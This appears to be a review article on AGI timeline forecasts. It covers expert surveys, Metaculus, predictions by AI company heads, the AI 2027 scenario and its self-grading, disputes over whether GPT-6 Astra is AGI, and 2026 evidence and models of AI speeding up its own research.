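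Critics have also suggested that people worried about AI are more likely to respond to the surveys. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of catastrophe as everyone else. This comparison is reassuring about the risk estimates, but it does not cover the forecast dates.

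The companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Their staff see new systems before outsiders do, but their money and reputations also depend on success. Including more of them would probably have made the dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

Answers varied widely in a much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the researchers, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so nearly a fifth of the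 researchers or more must have thought that the breakthrough had already happened or would come within five years.

### Dates for particular tasks

The forecasts of HLMI cannot be checked yet, but respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, some of which they expected within a few years. The table lists eight of these tasks. The dates in the last column are approximate where a skill improved gradually.

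| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still winning |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | Possible by about 2021 |
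| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Possible by about 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set with a general-purpose robot | 2024 | No robot could |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Possible by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Possible by about 2025 |

Seven of the eight dates have passed or fall in 2026. AI met four and missed three. If each task had even odds of being done by its date, AI should meet about half the dates, so the researchers did well on these seven. Their dates were too late for writing, translation and programming, and too early for both tasks that required a robot, despite Michie's warning about manual skill.

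The survey's large error was its forecast for the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. That forecast was about 25 years too slow. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

The Putnam forecast can be scored this early only because it was too slow. If AI still could not do the problems, the forecast would remain open until 2050. A list of the forecasts settled so far therefore overrepresents those that were too slow, just as the expired forecasts of AGI are all too optimistic. The seven tasks with earlier dates are a fairer sample, though a small one.

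### Mathematics and programming

Forecasts about mathematics continued to be too slow after 2016. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, for a four-month tournament described in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Participants gave their own forecasts, argued over them with others and could then revise them.

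Asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result AI systems achieved, and experts had given it 21.4%. The experts were less wrong on both questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions, where it is often right to expect things to stay as they are.

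Counting these two misses as separate failures would be unfair, because whatever made AI better at Olympiad problems also made it better at the MATH benchmark.

More recent forecasts about programming have also been too slow. For 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

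In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted the time horizons that METR, a research group, would measure for AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best time horizon was about one and a half hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For the experts' median forecast to be right, the best result could rise by only about 18 minutes in the nearly eight months that remained.

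Experts disagreed very widely on some questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, and the model did enough of the work to count, AI will have solved one fourteen years before the deadline. That would favour the more confident experts, but by less than three to one.

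### Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, so its medians respond to news much faster than survey results do. In 2020 the median date for the "first general AI system" was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and by late 2025 it was about 2033. In July 2026 Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032. This was still later than the date at the end of 2024, even though AI systems had been beating most forecasts about mathematics and programming.

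The median forecast on a separate question about "weakly general AI" also moved later, from around 2027 in early 2025 to August 2028 by July 2026, so the predicted date remained about two years away.

The question's terms probably explain part of this. One system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, and a company has little to gain from entering one system for all four tests. The date may move later even as systems improve, because nobody is trying to meet the terms.

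80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition in the question about the first general AI system as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, so a machine that could do any office job might fail. But it does not require long projects or original scientific insight, so a machine might pass without being able to do most office jobs. 80,000 Hours also notes that people who forecast on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI, and contrasts them with 33 superforecasters who used the same definition in 2022 and gave only a 25% chance of such a system by 2048.

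### From a benchmark to AGI

Experts were five years too slow about the Olympiad, but this is weak evidence that they will be at least five years too slow about AGI, because AGI arrives only when the last of the necessary abilities does. Suppose it requires twenty abilities, and an expert expects the last of them, learning a job over many months without forgetting, in 2050. If the other nineteen arrive ten years early and the last arrives when expected, AGI still arrives in 2050. Expecting AGI sooner because the other nineteen came early would be an example of the first-step fallacy.

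Mathematics and programming also suit AI unusually well. A computer can often check an answer automatically, so a company can have a model try millions of problems and train it on the attempts that succeed. A computer can't so quickly check whether someone has managed a department well. Experts' forecasts could therefore be far too slow for contests but roughly right for most jobs.

Still, the misses are evidence about AGI to the extent that they share a cause. If faster chips and better training made nineteen abilities arrive early, they will probably make the twentieth arrive early too, though perhaps by less. An expert who was surprised by the Olympiad result should therefore usually move the date for AGI earlier by some fraction of the error. That fraction depends on why the expert thought the last ability would take so long. An expert who was waiting for computers to reason through long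 problems has lost most of the reason for a late date, while one who was waiting for machines to learn from experience on the job has lost much less of it.

The record also helps in choosing between forecasters. The tournament's experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who trusted both groups equally about AI before July 2025 should then have shifted to about 79% trust in the experts and 21% in the superforecasters. The shift should be smaller for forecasts of AGI, because someone can understand progress in mathematics well and know little about what else a human-level machine needs.

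*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the institute's panel, found that its experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Experts' past forecasts have proved too slow, which is some reason to move towards the company heads' forecasts. But some of the dates the company heads gave have already passed, so the earliest available date is not necessarily the best one.

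## Dated forecasts by AI company heads and by AI 2027

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" and that AI's total computing would probably exceed that of all humans within five years. By the end of 2025, no AI could outthink every person in every area. On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes both statements and complains that Musk had quietly pushed the date back two years.

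Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, is right about the date. Musk's forecast horizon hardly changed, going from about 20 months to 16. But his new claim covers only work done on a computer, and he sounded surer after being wrong, writing "will" where he had said "my guess" and "probably". *Маск*, a Russian news report from sia.ru, adds that he had earlier expected AGI by 2029.

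### Forecasts from the other companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast testable and put its chance of coming true at around 6%. Redwood, which studies AI safety, still gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date.

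Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has mostly spoken of possibilities and goals. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence would possibly arrive in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. In October 2025 he announced an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and warned that the company might fail, according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. OpenAI also aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI made that judgment itself, using a definition in which people still direct the work.

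Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast the most in a short time. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. The midpoint of his range thus moved about four years earlier in ten months, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about the figures he gave in between.

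Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost everyone alive would fail that test, so it is much stricter than his definition, and a system could meet the definition in 2029 without passing the test.

| Forecaster | Made | What is to happen | How firmly | Date | In December 2026 |
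| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang | November 2023 | Software passes tests at a roughly human level | Expected | 2028 | Fulfilled, in his view |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | A guess | End of 2025 | Expired, wrong |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI exceeds all humans in total computing | Probably | 2029 | Open |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible | About 2030 to 2032 | Open |
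| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Expected | 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Expected | Early 2027 | Open for a few more months |
| Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | A goal | March 2028 | Open |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | Will happen | End of 2027 | Open |
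| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Expected | 2028 or 2029 | Open, after moving earlier |

(Altman's dates take "a few thousand" to mean two or three thousand.)

The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger scores public predictions. By August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five and found that only one, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. It lists as misses Musk's forecast for 2025, Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman had written only that the first agents "may" do so, but the site scores this as though he had said they would. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often company heads are right.

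People just as easily drop the hedges when they repeat a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and readers now judge him as if he had predicted it outright. A post on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander's blog, is much harder to misquote because it defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

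### What AI 2027 forecast

Alexander also co-wrote the best-known forecast of the period. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) described how AI might develop from unreliable agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over programming completely early in 2027, and research then goes faster and faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI.

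In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but by publication its authors' medians were later. For most of them, 2027 or 2028 was still about the most likely single year. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the other 55% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total chance does not reach 50% until after 2029. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong, but this will be only mild evidence against its authors' forecasts.

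Lifland also says that they chose to write a detailed story, which is less likely to be true than vague statements, because it gives people specific hypotheses to check. The authors have since checked many of them.

### How the authors graded it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and scored the pace of progress relative to the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace and judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose surprisingly slowly; the forecast for mid-2025 was 85%.

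The authors got 65% by first averaging the scores within categories of prediction. Averaging the scores of individual predictions directly gives 75%, and the median score is 84%, but the authors think these are worse measures.

AI 2027 put the start of the final acceleration about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, the intervals become 32 and 51 months, which moves the dates to late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected computing and staff to grow more slowly than before, so they moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

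The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. The objection was strong because the whole AI 2027 scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and its authors estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had forecast. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the forecast in February, had since overtaken it. Revenue is evidence that customers find the systems useful, but weak evidence of how much the systems help researchers.

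By July the authors had raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

### How their dates moved

Since AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland have mostly forecast the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the end of 2025 they moved their dates later. The Irish Examiner reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote. The reported coding date matches Lifland's median of early 2032, but Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

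Three months later, both moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median became mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. Their reasons included AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Some company researchers they respected also kept saying that automated research was close, but Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this little weight.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and changed their method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its engineers. Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 8 in two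 years, and programmers would be nine times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide what speed-up an automated coder would give, but that is easier to picture than the required time horizon.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

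They read METR's figures as showing that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had found it far behind. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and they had not worked out why the model failed. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasts moved by three years on this one uncertain estimate, so they could easily move back.

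The post's title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all", which is a stronger claim than its probabilities support. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, and he worries that some people are overreacting. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, but the authors urge companies to slow down. If the companies do, 2027 could pass without an intelligence explosion, and that wouldn't show whether the forecast was right.

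### Whether AGI arrived in September 2026

Whether Jensen Huang's forecast counts as correct depends heavily on how he defined AGI. According to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), in November 2023 he defined it as software that passes tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years. GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam eight months earlier, so the forecast was already close to true when he made it.

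In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested another standard for AGI, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang told Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (Kahn, 2026). TechSpot (2026) noted that Huang's September declaration about GPT-6 Astra, which he made without defining AGI, was therefore his second of the year.

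The main evidence for calling GPT-6 Astra AGI is its performance on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the adapter preserves its reasoning and also compresses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard set-up with reasoning at its maximum.

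Before Astra's release, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter seems to qualify, since TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what a customer could get out of Astra. But 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the score of OpenAI's previous model, which was 7.8% in the standard set-up. Many reports, including TNW's, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

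Neither score shows that Astra is AGI by ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is good evidence of efficient learning. But the levels are closed puzzles with fixed rules, so they don't test whether Astra can learn any skill a human can. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking so far.

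| Standard for AGI | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes tests at a roughly human level (Huang, 2023) | Beat the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met |
| Builds and runs a billion-dollar company (Fridman, 2026) | No known example | Not shown |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Efficient on closed puzzles | Not shown |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No published result on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks | Not shown |
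| Completes ten hard tasks (Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024) | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | Not met |

A forecast of AGI by 2028 is thus already correct by one of these standards and still open by the other four. EconoTimes (2026) points out that the GDPval result is missing. This matters most for OpenAI, because it defines AGI in terms of economic work. In independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

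On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He doubted that its abilities would carry over to open-ended real-world tasks, and said nobody yet knew how robust they were. He was harsher about Huang, accusing him of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

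*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of the opposite fault, saying that several of his ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. That is fair, since Marcus himself says only exceptional people could do some of them. But he and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published the tasks about twenty months before Astra, so he did not invent a harder test in response to it.

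Astra was soon one of several models with near-perfect scores. By late November ARC Prize listed scores above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though its table didn't show which set-up each had used. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had scored 30.2% in the standard set-up, but it cleared every level when run with software built by Nvidia. Hardly anyone had called Opus 5 AGI, which counts against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

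### The longer forecasts

Some experienced researchers expect a much longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the problems were solvable but hard, and that AI agents still could not learn continually from experience. He had learned from self-driving that a working demonstration is only a start. He estimated that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and that a product may need several such steps.

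Hassabis also says AI still lacks continual learning, along with memory and consistent reasoning. He and Karpathy largely agree on what is missing but disagree on how long it will take to develop. Karpathy's forecast runs to 2035. Rapid progress in 2026 makes a decade look long, but benchmark scores are better evidence of the early successes he had allowed for than of reliability.

Yann LeCun disagrees mainly about method. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because they lack an adequate model of the physical world. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and that Altman's forecast of a few thousand days came to much the same. Although LeCun was one of OpenAI's best-known critics, his forecast and Altman's were then only a few years apart. In September 2026 Altman said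 that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence, but that now "it may happen".

### Who gains from a short forecast

Company heads have an obvious interest in predicting early dates. Huang sells AI chips, and his September post said that Astra was trained on 100,000 of them. He had deleted an earlier version that said 300,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Marcus also accuses Musk of making forecasts that raise his companies' share prices. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

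But money does not explain all the short forecasts. On the day Huang celebrated, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Hassabis has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. People who want regulation have a reason to name an early date, just as people who want investment do, so even good motives can bias a forecast.

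The best defence of the companies' forecasts is that their leaders see systems nobody outside has tried. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this some support, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could look like steady progress, but that the acceleration is visible when the unreleased ones are included. He also asks why so many people needed to hear this from METR when the companies had been saying it for months.

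On that question the insiders did better than many outsiders. But seeing a model a few months early helps much more in forecasting the next year than the next five. Musk could see his own company's unreleased systems when he made his forecast for 2025. Hassabis had inside knowledge both when he forecast five to ten years and when he forecast two to three. Insiders also disagree. In the autumn of 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought AGI was already here, while Hassabis thought it was at least two years off.

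The critics also have a stake in whether the present approach succeeds. Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and he called Astra's use of symbolic models of its surroundings "extraordinarily vindicating". LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of AI he recommends instead of language models. Marcus did offer to back his view with money. He proposed a million-dollar bet against each of Musk's two forecasts, and says Musk never replied.

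## The claim of 2026 that AI has begun to speed up its own development

Many of the 2026 forecasts that human-level AI is near depend on the claim that AI systems now do enough AI research to speed up their own development. If that is true, past rates of progress are a poor guide to the next few years. Company staff and academics made the claim in several texts that year, but they disagreed about how far the process had gone.

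In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up the company's work. They thought the trend pointed to recursive self-improvement, which they defined as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, but they wrote "We are not there yet" and did not think it inevitable. In September, Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He was probably using the term more loosely than Favaro and Clark, since by Anthropic's own measure Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research.

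On 28 September, 22 researchers published the most careful version of the claim, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They use Good's term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. The gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, they write, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

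News reports often dropped such conditions. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) told Fortune's readers that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option of one, and they expected Anthropic to stop only if other leading developers verifiably stopped too. The September paper warns that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. Olson's (2026) headline for Axios, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, applies this warning to a much earlier stage, which the industry has already reached, according to Amodei.

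Chan and colleagues also mention "some tentative extrapolations" that suggest AI will handle months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. iNews24's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), a South Korean report, attributes to the researchers themselves the view that AI could do most such projects within two years. Wallstreetcn's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese report, has a headline about a year of progress taking only five weeks and gives the conditions later in the article. The Greek site InfoCom keeps the caveats, listing hardware limits, diminishing returns and the difficulty of full automation as reasons the explosion might not happen.

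### When feedback runs away and when it fades

The five-week figure comes from a simple model of what would happen if AI did all AI research. In the model, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. They get more research done, but each improvement is harder to find than the last because the easy ones have already been found. Progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

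Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, r, roughly how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes faster than the last. If it is 1, the pace stays the same, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

The worked example uses the average of estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives an r of about 1.39. With these figures, doubling the number of researchers gets 2.6 times as much research done, while each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the last. The first doubling of quality takes 4.5 months, about today's pace, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

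The table compares this with a case below the threshold, in which AI researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number gets only 1.7 times as much done. Everything else is the same.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.76 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research done by twice as many researchers | 2.6 times as much | 1.7 times as much |
| Research needed for the next doubling | Twice as much | Twice as much |
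| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| Ninth doubling | About two weeks | 17 months |
| All nine | About 17 months | More than seven years |

In the first case, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. In the second, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

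The evidence does not rule out the second case. The central estimates of r for the three research areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the areas the 90% range extends below 0.76. The estimates also use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates of r too high.

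The figure of 2.6 is a reason to take that problem seriously, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they get done. Yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. They also say that estimates of r could be too low, for example because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

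The model also leaves out the time each pass through the loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this "generation time" is pivotal and that other researchers have neglected it. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling in the first column needed its own three-month training run, the nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. Progress would also level off at 1.5 times today's pace, unless each new generation brought a larger gain than the last. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

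Researchers also disagree on what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues point out that this can happen in an equation but not on real computers. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Such growth might compress years of progress into months, which Chan and colleagues would call an explosion but Cunningham and colleagues would not.

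### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the percentages may be wrong, but the ratings would have had to become far more lenient within six months to account for the whole rise.

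A share of 26% does not imply a large increase in speed. If people used to do that work and now spend no time on it, they can do about 1.35 times as much as before (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

Other Anthropic figures look more dramatic. In the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

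Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so the gain in training a real model would probably be smaller, but the comparison between models is fair.

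In another test, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

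The evidence on judgement is much weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's actual next move 64% of the time. This is a low standard, because Anthropic had picked moments when people went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, the second copy rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

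Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. They say most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a reasonable description of recent years, but it would be less relevant if the next advance needed a new approach, as they admit it might.

### Time horizons

Public evidence comes mainly from METR's time horizons, which here measure the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Favaro and Clark report that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. They say the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR's January 2026 analysis put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Anthropic's two examples are closer to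 METR's figure, since going from four minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone who extends the line. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Time horizon in June 2028 | In working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 7,700 hours | Nearly four years |
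| 4 months | 1,500 hours | About nine months |
| 7 months | 190 hours | About five weeks |

Chan and colleagues cite the three-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, but make the cautious forecast that AI will manage tasks of several months by mid-2028. The forecast would still hold if the doubling time were four months, but not if it went back to seven.

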